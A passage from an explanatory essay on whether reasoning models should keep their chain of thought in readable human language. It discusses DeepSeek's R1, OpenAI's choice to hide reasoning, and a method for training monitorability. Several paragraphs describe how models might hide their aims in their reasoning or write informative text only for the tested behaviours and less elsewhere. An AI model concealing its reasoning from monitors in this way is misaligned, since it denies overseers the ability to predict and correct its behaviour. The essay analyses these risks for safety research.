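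DeepSeek's researchers, however, saw R1-Zero's raw reasoning as a reason to hope that a system could discover more if it didn't have to reason like a person. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences and the concepts that Schut and colleagues found show that a learner without human examples can go beyond what people know, at least in board games.

These examples are better evidence that learning without imitation is useful than that unreadable reasoning is useful. Any Go player can write down AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences in ordinary notation. Mathematicians express new ideas in existing languages and add a term or symbol when they need one. A reward for correct answers can favour an unfamiliar method even if the model describes it in plain English.

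The better argument for giving up human language is that some concepts useful in the intermediate steps may have no name, like the directions in AlphaZero's network, and describing them in words could be slow or lose some of their meaning. Even so, unreadable text doesn't necessarily express more than readable text. R1's gibberish mostly came with wrong answers, though a commenter on nostalgebraist's post maintains that such text has a structure people could learn if they tried.

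In DeepSeek's test of the language reward, making the model's writing more readable reduced its performance only slightly. But the test compared one human language with a mixture of two, so it doesn't measure what a model might gain from using its own notation.

People who want to preserve readable reasoning disagree about how to do it. Pachocki favours rewarding only outcomes and leaving the chain of thought alone, because a model trained this way, he argues, has no direct incentive to hide its aims in its reasoning. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect this approach, since a company that displays the text will come under pressure to correct it.

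DeepSeek shows R1's reasoning to users and shaped it for their benefit, using rewritten examples and the language reward. These methods made the reasoning easier to read but did not directly reward faithfulness. They may even have made it harder to judge, because the same process that made it more readable also gave it a friendly tone.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes a different kind of intervention, which trains a model's reasoning to keep information about the output without singling out any particular behaviour as good or bad. A model learns to write reasoning that leads to a high reward, but that reasoning may not be enough for a monitor to predict how the model will behave. Training a model to reason briefly, for instance, can remove details that the monitor needs but the model doesn't. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that earlier training had made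 harder to monitor, and it also improved predictions of safety-related behaviour for models without such damage.

This is promising because it targets what the text reveals rather than how human it sounds. But it breaks Pachocki's rule against supervising the reasoning, and a model could still learn to write informative text for the behaviours in the tests and less informative text elsewhere. For now, the case for keeping human language seems stronger than the case for abandoning it, because the known downside is small and the AlphaZero studies show how laborious the alternative is. However, a developer who keeps human language can still lose much of the benefit if better pretraining lets the model do more of its reasoning before it starts writing.
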